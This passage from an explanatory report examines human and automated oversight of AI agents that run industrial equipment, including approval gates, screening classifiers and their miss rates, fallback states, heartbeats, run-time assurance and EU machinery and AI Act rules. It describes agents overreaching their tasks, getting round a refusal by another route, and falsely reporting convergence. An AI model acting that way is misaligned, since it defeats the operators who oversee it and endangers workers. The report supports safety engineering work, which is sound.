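Large pools of operators also keep waits shorter, because a request can go to whoever is free. When one operator handles 15 three-minute requests an hour, the average wait is 9 minutes. When three operators share 45 such requests an hour, each is just as busy, but the average wait falls to about 2.3 minutes. A factory with a single operator on the night shift therefore can't copy a ratio from a pool of 70.

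A single event can make many machines ask for help at once and overwhelm even a large pool of human supervisors. In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, and Waymo acknowledged in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that the spike in requests created a backlog, with delays that added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

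The queue formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so it doesn't cover shared failures. If a steam failure stopped ten tanks at once, ten agents would ask for help together. With one supervisor spending 3 minutes on each request, the last agent would wait 27 minutes, even on an otherwise quiet day. Staffing therefore has to allow for the worst shared failure as well as the average hour.

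Limiting the number of machines also helps. In its letter to Markey, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will cut the number of available robotaxis, bring in more staff or transfer work to another centre if necessary. A factory could likewise wait to start another wash while two requests are waiting.

A quick answer can still be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators, describes a Waymo vehicle in Austin that stopped for a school bus picking up children on 12 January 2026. The vehicle sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, but the vehicle had correctly stopped and the human check undid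 that. In the tank job, an operator's "yes" should likewise never override an interlock.

### Fewer and larger decisions

The most obvious remedy is to cut the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a finite budget and argues that asking for approval of everything is less safe than asking for fewer approvals. The earlier calculation for the tank follows the same logic. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's figures is consistent with this argument, although nobody has shown that an operator who gets three requests a day stays at the higher rate.

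People who see fewer permission prompts don't necessarily judge them better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people set rules in advance for what an agent could do, could never do or had to ask about. They saw fewer prompts about overreach (actions that went beyond the task) than people using the other two designs, but they approved more of them, and the rules gave less protection than approving actions as they came up. Of the 148 overreach actions that the agent carried out under the rules, users had approved 133 when it asked. This may be partly because people saw prompts only for actions they had been willing to consider.

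The 39% refusal rate for plans gives some indirect support for combining small decisions into a larger one. A plan gives the reader a purpose and an order of steps to judge, and many possible reasons to disagree. For the tank, it makes sense for the operator to spend most of their reading time on the plan review. But a careless approval would then cover the whole wash, which is another reason to keep the later gates.

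After a refusal, the agent may try another way to achieve the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this as normal behaviour for software agents, but a problem when the user objected to the purpose and not just the command. If the operator refuses to let the agent open the drain because the liquid is too hot, the refusal should also cover every other way of emptying the tank, such as through the sampling valve, until the liquid has cooled.

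### Automated screening before the operator looks

Screening software can handle most requests so that people see only the doubtful ones. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual order. The software first applies rules that forbid some actions outright, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends the rest to a person. For the tank, the rules could forbid opening the hatch valve during a wash, allow temperature readings, and send a change of cleaning time to the operator.

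Fixed rules are poorly suited to judging actions whose danger depends on what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using a language model for these actions. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower check then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

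On 10,000 real commands from Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with both checks could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

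Harder cases produce far more misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode had a miss rate of 81% in an outside test. Researchers from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong, and ETH Zurich built the test from 128 scenarios with deliberately ambiguous permissions, such as requests to clean up files or cancel jobs. Machine Heart is a news outlet describing the test second-hand, and a language model made the first judgment of which actions were dangerous. Still, the gap between 81% and the 11% missed in Anthropic's experiment shows how much a classifier's score depends on the cases chosen.

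Screening software could help operators by making dangerous requests a larger share of what they review. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 commands are dangerous. If the software performed as well as the full version of auto mode, it would flag about 8 of them, along with 40 harmless ones. The operator would see 48 requests instead of 10,000, and one in six would be dangerous instead of one in 1,000. The picture-search experiment suggests that people would miss a smaller share of the dangerous requests at that rate, although no study has tested this with equipment.

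The other two dangerous commands would never reach the operator. Letting the operator release flagged commands can also reduce the benefit. If operators wrongly released three in ten of the dangerous commands the software caught, the share of all dangerous commands stopped would fall from 83% to 58%. A flagged command should therefore stay blocked unless the operator can give a specific reason to release it.

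When auto mode blocks a command, it normally returns it to the agent, which tries something safer. It calls in the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Waiting that long may be tolerable in a software project with backups, but the operator should be called after a single blocked attempt to release caustic.

A factory also can't buy a screening model that catches mistakes with its tanks at Anthropic's rate, because Anthropic focused on coding mistakes it had recorded, such as deleted files and leaked passwords. Plant engineers would have to collect their own examples of bad valve settings and temperatures and measure how many the model misses. Until then, screening is best used to remove harmless requests and add warnings, while the approvals at the three grave or irreversible points stay in place.

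### Rotation and manual practice

In Mackworth's clock experiments, people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. This supports rotating the person who watches the heating and circulation, but rotation is less obviously useful for approvals that come only three times in a wash. Each change of operator also risks losing information, such as the residue note in the shift log.

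The driverless vehicle companies differ widely on breaks. Aurora (2026) assigns its remote specialists 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their workstations. May Mobility requires a lunch break and a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, and it removes anyone too tired to continue. Tesla typically schedules seven and a half hours of active work with two 15-minute breaks and half an hour for lunch. The letters include no error rates, so they don't show which arrangement works best.

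Practice is a remedy for lost skill. If an agent washes the tank every day, the operator could run one wash a month by hand and calculate how long heating should take. The skill-decay research supports regular practice, but it doesn't establish whether once a month is enough. A simulator is better for practicing emergencies that would be too dangerous to create in a tank full of caustic.

Practising with a faulty assistant may also help supervisors catch errors. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with software that diagnosed faults. Students who had seen the software fail during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only been told that it could fail, though some still didn't check enough. The tank's operator could practise on a simulated wash in which the agent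 confidently reports the wrong level. A plant can also insert harmless test errors into live work to measure how many its operators catch.

Training needs to continue after workers are first certified. Waymo retrains its remote workers every six months and, if one makes a mistake, immediately withdraws their certification until they have had further training. That may keep standards high, but it could also discourage people from reporting their own mistakes. Aurora's policy prohibits retaliation against people who report fatigue or safety concerns. Such a policy seems at least as important for a factory that wants to find out why an operator approved the wrong command.

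### What a person adds

A classifier that catches more bad commands than a person may still lack information that the person has. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, which the user is best able to judge. Anthropic therefore says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems when it reported the 13.6% catch rate in August 2026.

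A person supervising equipment may also know things that no software can detect. A mechanic may have mentioned that the seal is seeping, the liquid may smell wrong, or someone's toolbox may be beside the open hatch. Perseverance's drivers changed the planned route because they had ground-level pictures that Claude lacked. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had no such advantage, since everything they needed was in the prompt. This difference is the best reason to expect a tank operator to do better than 13.6%, provided that the operator has separate information and time to use it.

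Another reason to have a human supervisor is authority. An operator can delay production, send people out of the room and overrule the planner who wants the tank by two o'clock. Software can be allowed to stop the pump by itself, but it can't settle a dispute about whether meeting a delivery deadline is worth a risk to the cleaning crew. That requires someone whom other staff will obey and who can say no without the agent's permission.

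A named person is also responsible for the decision, so they have a reason to investigate before approving a command, and an injured worker has someone to question afterwards. But responsibility doesn't make errors easier to spot, and it is unfair to blame an operator for missing one bad command after 50 good ones, with three minutes to review each. If operators catch few errors under those conditions, the managers who set the workload should also be held responsible.

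Under the cost rule given earlier, a quick check can be worthwhile even if it catches only a small share of bad commands. But if a command could injure someone, interlocks and physical barriers have to prevent the injury even when the operator approves the command.

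## What the equipment does when a check fails or nobody answers

The operator may be busy with another tank when a request arrives, or a check may fail when the agent is halfway through a step. The equipment has to stay in some condition while people find out what went wrong, and engineers should choose that condition before the task starts. They have four main fallbacks to choose from:

- stop the action, for example by shutting the water valve partway through filling
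- hold the equipment where it is, with whatever pumping or cooling it needs to stay there
- return it to the state it was in before the step
- let a simpler controller finish the step without the agent

The equipment can stop, return to its earlier state, or finish what it was doing. Stopping works if nothing continues by itself afterwards. Returning works if the equipment can safely reverse what it has done, as it can with valves on dry pipes but not with a tank that already contains caustic. Finishing is best when being partway through is worse than being at the start or the end, as when a robot arm is carrying an open flask across a walkway.

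### When stopping makes things worse

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, which has to keep working, such as emergency cooling. Reactions that give off heat often need active protection. HSE warns that losing just the cooling or the stirring can start a runaway reaction, in which heat speeds up the reaction, which then produces more heat.

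On 19 December 2007, T2 Laboratories in Florida was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive. According to the US agency that investigates chemical accidents (CSB, 2009), the operator probably switched off the heating at about 149 °C, as the procedure required, but the reaction kept raising the temperature. The operator probably started the cooling at about 182 °C, and the temperature still rose. At 1:23 pm, a colleague called the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor exploded, killing four people and injuring 32. Switching off the heating at that stage could not have helped, because it was probably already off. CSB found that a single fault could disable the cooling system and that the company had not recognized the danger of a runaway reaction.

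Nuclear fuel still gives off heat after a reactor shuts down. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically after the earthquake, and emergency generators started when the outside power failed. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, the tsunami then flooded the generators and other electrical equipment, and the seawater pumps used for cooling stopped.

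The invented tank has a mild version of this problem. If the heater and the pump stop together, the hot heater sits in still liquid, and the layer around it can boil. The fallback for heating is therefore to turn the heater off and keep the pump on, which requires electricity. HSE recommends valves and switches that move to their safe position when they lose power or signal, for example with a spring. A spring can shut the caustic valve but can't run the pump, so the factory needs either a backup power supply for the pump or a test showing that the tank stays safe without one. The controller should also measure the flow to check that the fallback is working.

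### A fallback for each step

The approved plan for the tank listed one fallback per step. It is better to list two, one for a failed check and one for an agent or operator who stops responding, because a failed check is a reason to doubt the equipment, while equipment may still be working normally when nobody responds.

| Step (invented example) | If a check fails | If the agent or operator goes silent | How long the tank can stay like that |
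|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the tank is empty and its hatch shut | Keep the water locked off | The same | Indefinitely |
| 2. Set the valves | Keep the water off and return the valves to their earlier positions | Keep the water off | Indefinitely |
| 3. Fill with water | Shut the water valve | The controller stops the water at 1,000 litres | Days |
| 4. Start the pump | Stop the pump | Leave the pump on if the flow is normal | A day |
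| 5. Add caustic | Shut the caustic valve, keep the pump on and call the operator | The same | One shift |
| 6. Heat | Heater off, pump on | The same | A few hours |
| 7. Circulate | Heater off, pump on | The controller finishes the 45 minutes, then heater off, pump on | A few hours |
| 8. Cool and drain | Shut the drain valve and keep cooling | The same | A few hours |

The last column shows how long people have to sort out the problem. A fallback that lasts a few hours is not much use if the factory is unstaffed all weekend, so the factory should have someone on call before it starts step 5.

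Fallbacks can also conflict. The pump should keep running if the tank overheats but stop if a pipe is leaking, because it would push caustic out through the leak. If both happen at once, the leak should take priority, since caustic can burn someone within seconds. Engineers should decide these priorities in advance and program them into the controller, which can still apply them if the agent or network fails.

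### The three stop categories

The international standard IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop a machine, which differ in what happens to the power supplied to its actuators (the motors and other devices that make it move).

| Stop category | What happens | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | Danger, if a sudden loss of power creates no new hazard | A conveyor belt that stops almost at once |
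| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Danger, if the machine needs power to brake or reach a safe position | A centrifuge that uses its motor to brake |
| 2 | The machine stops under control, and the power stays on | A pause in normal operation | A robot arm that holds a sample while the agent waits for approval |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that engineers choose a stop category based on a risk assessment. According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, they may use categories 0 and 1 when there is danger, but category 2 only for a change of operating mode. Category 2 is convenient for an agent waiting for approval because the machine keeps its position. But a powered arm can move if its controller fails, so the power needs to be off before anyone reaches into the machine.

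Resuming after a category 0 stop takes more work. Under NFPA 79, an American standard with the same three categories, the machine has to be reset to its initial state, according to Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations*. An agent that assumes the machine is still where it stopped may therefore send the wrong next command.

The stop categories describe how a machine stops moving, not whether the process inside it is safe. Cutting the power to a reactor's cooling pump is a valid category 0 stop, but it could cause an explosion.

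### When no answer comes

A confirmation gate should treat an unanswered request as a refusal. When a request expires at the tank's gate, the system should start the fallback and call a second person. If silence counted as approval, the equipment would carry out commands that nobody had time to read when a shift was busy.

The agent can stop the pump during a leak without approval, because an action that would make the equipment safer should not be refused by default. Any other action that only moves the equipment towards an agreed safe state should also be allowed without approval, provided engineers have checked that an unnecessary stop does little harm.

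Refusal can also do harm if the equipment has to wait in a bad place, as in the San Francisco power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote workers. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) explains that a car that sends a question about a dark traffic signal waits until someone answers. This caused no notable problems for the first five hours, but from about 5 pm some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

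Between noon and 11 pm, the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the count overstates the effect of the unanswered requests. But *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that officials at a city hearing watched video of fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

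The emergency services also had trouble getting help. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, reports that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for its slow responses to both the hotline and its cars. A factory should therefore make sure that its second contact isn't busy with the same emergency as the first.

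During the power outage, Waymo eventually directed its cars to pull over and park. Parking is a better fallback than waiting in an intersection, but a car must be able to do it without an answer from a person. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also took down mobile networks, and a car that has lost its connection can't receive an order to park. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in questions from its cars about traffic lights without power. It has also added a way to tell the cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often.

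### Heartbeats and deadlines

When a controller receives nothing from an agent, the agent may still be working, or it may have crashed or lost its connection. Engineers can partly resolve this uncertainty with a heartbeat, a short message that the agent's program sends at regular intervals. If several messages in a row fail to arrive, the controller starts the fallback. With a message every 5 seconds and a limit of three misses, the tank's controller would detect a lost connection in about 15 seconds. A limit of one miss would be faster, but a single lost message would then interrupt the wash.

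A heartbeat shows only that a program is running. The agent in the trapped-ion experiment, which repeatedly reported that it had converged when it was stuck, could have sent heartbeats throughout. Du and colleagues warn that an agent can also keep running after it stops receiving observations, and say that monitoring should not report it as healthy.

So each step also needs a deadline based on physical progress. Filling the tank should take 20 minutes, so the controller can shut the water valve after 25 minutes whatever the agent reports. If the level has not risen after two minutes, the controller can stop earlier.

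The language model often runs on a remote server, which can fail while everything at the plant is working. The agent's program may then try again or switch to a different model. Du and colleagues say the program should tell the user about such a switch or require their approval. They also recommend that an agent's exclusive lock on an instrument expire safely if the agent fails. The tank's controller should complete the fallback before it releases the lock, so that a second agent can't take over while the heater is still on.

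People also need a way to run the equipment without the agent. The agent is optional in B-PILOT, a program under development for several beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source, so scientists can still use the program's ordinary screens when no language model is available.

### How early to raise the alarm

Suppose that during step 7, a leak lowers the tank to about 700 litres and a fault leaves the 100-kilowatt heater on full power. The smaller volume warms by 2 °C a minute. Above 95 °C, a seal may fail and spray hot caustic. After the heater switches off, the heat stored in its metal raises the liquid by another 5 °C, so the heater must be off by the time the liquid reaches 90 °C. (The residue will already have burned on at 75 °C, but the 95 °C limit protects people.)

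If someone or something needs t minutes to switch off the heater, the latest temperature for the alarm is

95 − 5 − 2 × t

| Who or what responds (invented example) | Time needed | Latest alarm or trigger temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | 10 seconds | 89.7 °C |
| Operator at the screen | 4 minutes | 82 °C |
| Operator across the site | 10 minutes | 70 °C |

An alarm at 70 °C would go off during every normal wash, because today's wash runs at 72 °C. When the recipe calls for 80 °C, even an operator who took just over five minutes would need an alarm set below the normal temperature. The four minutes must also include any time the operator spends finishing another request.

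In process engineering, the process safety time is the time between an alarm and the hazard. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) calculates it by dividing the difference between the alarm setting and the limit by the rate of change. An alarm at 82 °C is 13 °C below the limit, so at 2 °C per minute the process safety time is 6.5 minutes. Stored heat takes up 2.5 of those minutes, leaving the operator 4.

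Four minutes is very little time for an operator to notice an alarm, understand it, decide what to do and act. Akintoye and Harrow cite an industry guide that recommends allowing at least 20 to 30 minutes if a plant relies on the alarm for safety. They simulated three faults in a chemical plant, and all three left far less time. In one, hot gas leaving a compressor went from the alarm setting of 80 °C to the limit of 120 °C too quickly for an operator to be a reliable safeguard.

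Even with enough time, operators don't always respond correctly. HSE says designers typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on one demand in ten, or at best one in 100 if the plant takes exceptional care over its alarms, instructions and training. These planning assumptions apply to clear alarms with a known response, so they don't show that an operator would catch 90% of harmful requests from an agent.

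Where harm could occur before a person can respond, protection must be automatic. The tank should have an automatic cut-off even though an alert operator could just about act in time. Britain's Institute of Measurement and Control (InstMC) describes a common rule of thumb that automatic protection should respond in less than half the process safety time, which is a judgment about how much margin is enough. If the cut-off is set at 89 °C, there are 30 seconds before the liquid reaches 90 °C, and a 10-second response uses a third of that time.

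The alarm then has to move from 82 °C to 81 °C to give the operator four full minutes before the cut-off acts. A timer can cover slower faults. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) describes a refinery steam system that should run at 230 °C. At 280 °C, a timer starts, which gives the control system a chance to cool the steam with more water. If the steam is still too hot when the timer runs out, the system shuts down. On the tank, the 81 °C alarm could start a four-minute timer, and the heater would switch off if the liquid was still above 81 °C when the timer ran out. This would help if the temperature got stuck at 84 °C, too low to trigger the cut-off, and nobody answered the alarm.

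The cut-off needs its own thermometer. If it shared one with the control system and that thermometer read 6 °C too low, the cut-off would act at a true temperature of 95 °C, and stored heat would then raise the liquid to 100 °C. HSE recommends comparing the protection system's readings with the control system's, which would reveal a difference before an emergency. Akintoye and Harrow cite the Buncefield oil depot, where a faulty level sensor kept the alarm from reaching the operator and a separate safety switch also failed. The tank overflowed, and an explosion followed.

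### Run-time assurance: switching to a simpler controller

Run-time assurance extends the idea of a temperature cut-off from one measurement to the equipment's whole state, such as its speed, position and pressure. In a common version called the Simplex architecture, an advanced controller runs the equipment while a monitor checks the equipment's state. If the equipment comes too close to a limit, a switch gives control to a simpler backup controller that engineers have verified. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up.

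The monitor has to switch while the backup can still recover. Before it allows a command, it predicts the equipment's state at the next check. The command goes through only if two conditions hold:

1. The equipment will stay within its limits until the next check.
2. From the state it will then be in, the backup can still keep it within its limits.

For the overheating tank, the backup is "heater off, pump on". If T is the temperature now and D is the number of minutes until the monitor can next switch the heater off, the heater may stay on only if

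T + 2 × D + 5 ≤ 95

If D is half a minute, the monitor must switch at 89 °C, the same temperature as the cut-off. If D is 5 minutes, it must switch at 80 °C, so a slow monitor leaves the agent a much smaller temperature range to work in.

Proving in advance that a backup is safe can be difficult. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made during operation. In this type of design, software can calculate where the backup would take the equipment and keep the latest path it found to be safe. If the software can't find a new safe path, the equipment follows the stored one.

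Mehmood and colleagues tested their method on neural networks that controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft. The networks occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions. The researchers also proved that the architecture is safe, but the proof depends on the accuracy of the aircraft model used to make the predictions. A real aircraft that turned more slowly than its model could still crash.

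In the traditional Simplex design, the backup keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) introduces a version that can return control to a neural network and retrain it during operation. The paper applies it to a rover crossing an obstacle field and an artificial pancreas, among other cases. Returning control automatically makes sense for a rover that has steered around a rock, but for the tank, a person should find out why the heater stuck on before control is returned.

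*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than verifying the controller. This is useful for LLM agents, which are too complex to verify fully. But the monitor can enforce only the limits that engineers give it. It also needs a backup controller that can recover from errors, and some errors, such as sending caustic down the wrong drain, can't be undone.

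### Trying again and handing over

After a failure, the agent may be able to retry, as Osprey does a limited number of times. At the Advanced Light Source, the agent also saves its progress and sorts errors by type, according to Hellert and colleagues. The limit on retries should depend on the action. The tank's agent can safely repeat a reading three times or send a valve the shut command twice, but it should never automatically repeat the caustic dose.

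Suppose the dosing pump stops after adding 12 of the 20 litres. Repeating the 20-litre command would bring the total to 32 litres. Du and colleagues warn that giving each operation a unique number doesn't guarantee that the equipment carries it out exactly once, and that an operation involving several systems may finish only partly. The agent should therefore find out how much caustic went in, then ask the operator to approve the remaining 8 litres as a new command.

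If the retries run out, the agent has to hand the job over. Du and colleagues say that a handover should include the goal, equipment, constraints, procedure versions, evidence, completed observations and unresolved questions. An operator taking over a tank of hot caustic first needs to know its current state and how long it will stay safe. If the heater fails during step 7, the agent could start its message with "Tank 2 at 68 °C and falling, heater off, pump on, safe until 14:00". It could then explain that the heater failed 20 minutes into the 45-minute wash, that two restart commands had no effect, and that the cause is unknown.

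The readings in this message should come directly from the control system. The fallback should continue until the operator confirms taking over, because an on-screen message may go unread.

### Resuming halfway through a task

HSE advises that a safety trip should not reset itself without good justification. If the tank's heater came back on whenever the liquid cooled to 88 °C, it would repeatedly heat the liquid to the cut-off temperature, and the cut-off would be working as a thermostat. A person should reset the cut-off after finding out why it tripped, and the agent should not have permission to reset it.

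The agent's saved record shows where it left off, but the equipment may have changed since then. Du and colleagues describe an agent at an X-ray instrument that skips scans already recorded as complete when it restarts. This works because a finished scan stays finished, but a valve that the agent shut at 09:00 may be open at 11:00, especially if the operator has been working on the tank by hand.

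Before the tank's agent resumes, someone should repeat the checks on everything the remaining steps depend on. The operator confirms that nobody is working on the tank and compares the valves with the plan. The pump runs for a few minutes to mix the liquid, and then the instruments measure its level, temperature, flow and caustic strength. If any reading is outside its approved range, the agent needs a new plan and a new approval.

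Elapsed time needs checking too. The record shows that 20 minutes of the 45-minute wash are complete, but the liquid may have been cooling for an hour. Nobody has shown that 20 hot minutes, a cool hour and another 25 hot minutes clean the tank as well as 45 minutes without a break. Reheating the liquid and restarting the 45 minutes is safer. This adds 20 minutes of washing but may save the next batch of food.

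## What laws, standards and official guidance require

Most laws and standards require that somebody can stop the equipment, but let the manufacturer or the factory decide which steps need approval. European law has specific rules for only a few moments in the tank job, including restarting equipment after a stop. An EU regulation binds companies directly, while a technical standard usually binds only those whose contract, permit or national law refers to it. Official guidance is not binding.

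### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. These systems must be designed to allow human oversight, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* (text as of 27 July 2026). This duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

*Article 14 human oversight* reproduces the list of things the person in charge must be able to do: interpret the system's output correctly, decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". A stop button that cut the power to both the heater and the pump in the invented tank might not meet the "safe state" requirement, because the liquid around the hot heater could boil.

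Nothing on the EU AI Act's list of oversight measures requires a person to approve a step before it happens. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so a provider might decide that a dangerous step needs human confirmation, but the Act doesn't say which steps are dangerous enough. The Act requires confirmation before action only when a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait. Two people must then separately confirm the match. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial commentary, this is the only place where the Act specifies how many people are needed.

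Article 14 also names automation bias, and requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that this duty is hard to enforce, and that the Act, by focusing on providers, neglects design and context as causes of the bias. The training experiment described earlier supports the criticism, because a warning alone helped the students less than seeing the software fail. A warning in the manual may therefore satisfy the Act without reducing over-reliance much.

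The factory, which the Act calls the deployer, decides how many tanks each operator supervises and how long a shift lasts. Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it sets no limit on their workload.

### When the high-risk duties begin

No provider has to comply with Article 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. For AI in regulated products, they begin on 2 August 2028.

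Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model, so a company that has sold one unit by then can keep selling identical ones. Agents may not keep the exemption for long, since replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

The tank's agent may not be high-risk. Annex III doesn't cover food factories, so the agent would have to qualify through the product it belongs to, for example as a "safety component". Under the Omnibus's revised definition, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and the explanatory text excludes systems meant solely for automation or convenience. An agent that washes tanks to save labour therefore has no safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure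 endangers people or property, which could cover an agent that can release caustic. Other conditions apply too, such as whether the law requires an outside body to assess the product. A factory should get the supplier's classification and reasons in writing.

Many of the research agents described earlier would fall outside the Act even if they ran in Europe, because it exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research.

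Providers and deployers, including the factory, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether or not the agent is high-risk. Since July 2026, the Act has stated that they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of understanding. The tank's operator should therefore get some training, but the law doesn't require the operator to be able to spot a bad request.

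### How the 2026 amendments treat machinery

Under the Omnibus, Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. The Omnibus moves the EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, to a part of the Act's list of product laws where only a few of the Act's articles apply. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

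The new requirements have to reflect the Act's rules on the design of high-risk systems, including Article 14 on human oversight, and on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A machine's manufacturer will therefore have to make oversight possible. But the European Union's list of rules to reflect omits Article 26, so the amendments don't carry over the factory's duty to assign competent people with the authority to oversee the machine. General workplace safety law still applies, but it wasn't written with agents in mind.

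### What the Machinery Regulation says about steps

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It mainly binds manufacturers, but a factory that adds an agent to an existing machine can take on the manufacturer's duties if the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and therefore requires new protection.

The European Union's machinery requirements apply more directly to individual steps than anything in Article 14. Before a machine starts, the operator must be able to make sure from the controls that nobody is in the danger zone, or the machine must be unable to start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and allow people time to leave or prevent it from starting. This is the concern behind step 1 of the tank job.

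Someone must normally operate a control deliberately to start a machine, restart it after any stop or significantly change its operating conditions. But a machine in automatic mode may do all three without a person, provided that this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. An agent that heats the tank would probably be using automatic mode, so whether anyone has to approve its actions depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

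The regulation's closest equivalent to a confirmation gate is its rule that controls able to perform several actions must clearly display the action and make it "subject to confirmation, where necessary". It doesn't define when confirmation is necessary. Another rule prevents two control positions from being used at once, except to stop the machine, much like the common lock that Du and colleagues want for scientific instruments.

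While the machine runs, stop commands must take priority over start commands, and a lost connection or power failure must not create a hazard. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Remote-controlled mobile machinery must also stop automatically if it receives no validation signal within a set time, so the law requires a form of the heartbeat described earlier.

Several rules apply to machinery with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at any time to keep it safe. Where relevant, it must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why. Software that performs a safety function must record data about its safety decisions, and this data must be kept for a year. A language model whose parameters stay fixed in use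 might not count as self-evolving, so these rules may not apply to every agent.

Under the ergonomics rules, manufacturers should avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and a work rate set by the machine. Watching a normal wash for 45 minutes in case something goes wrong is the sort of task that Mackworth's clock experiments showed people do badly. To meet this requirement, a manufacturer should have an alarm call the operator instead.

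### The supervisor of a driverless machine

The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless forklift that brings drums of caustic to the tank. It defines a supervisory function as non-permanent remote surveillance through a device that receives information and can give limited orders. The machine can't operate unless this function is active.

It lets the supervisor only start or stop the machine, or move it to a safe position and state. These commands work only while the machine's protective devices are operational and the supervisor can see its movements and working area, directly or by camera. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and send an alert when a situation requires intervention.

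The European Union also requires the forklift's own control system to perform the safety functions, even when the supervisor gave the order. A remote command to start must not override the forklift's detection of a person in its way. The Waymo car that passed a school bus after a remote worker's wrong answer shows why this limit is sensible, although other laws cover road vehicles.

The supervisor does not have to approve each trip. Under the law, the supervisor's role is to intervene when needed, while guards or sensors protect people continuously. This division suits a forklift, which usually becomes safe when it stops, but it would suit a tank of hot caustic less well, because some of the worst errors there happen too fast for a supervisor to react.

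### CISA's guidance for industrial equipment

Outside Europe, the most relevant official text is the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners, including Australia's cyber agency. It is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and says that all of it is voluntary. Its firmest statement is that AI such as LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology, the equipment and software that control physical processes. The reasons it gives are that AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and that models can make up plausible but false data.

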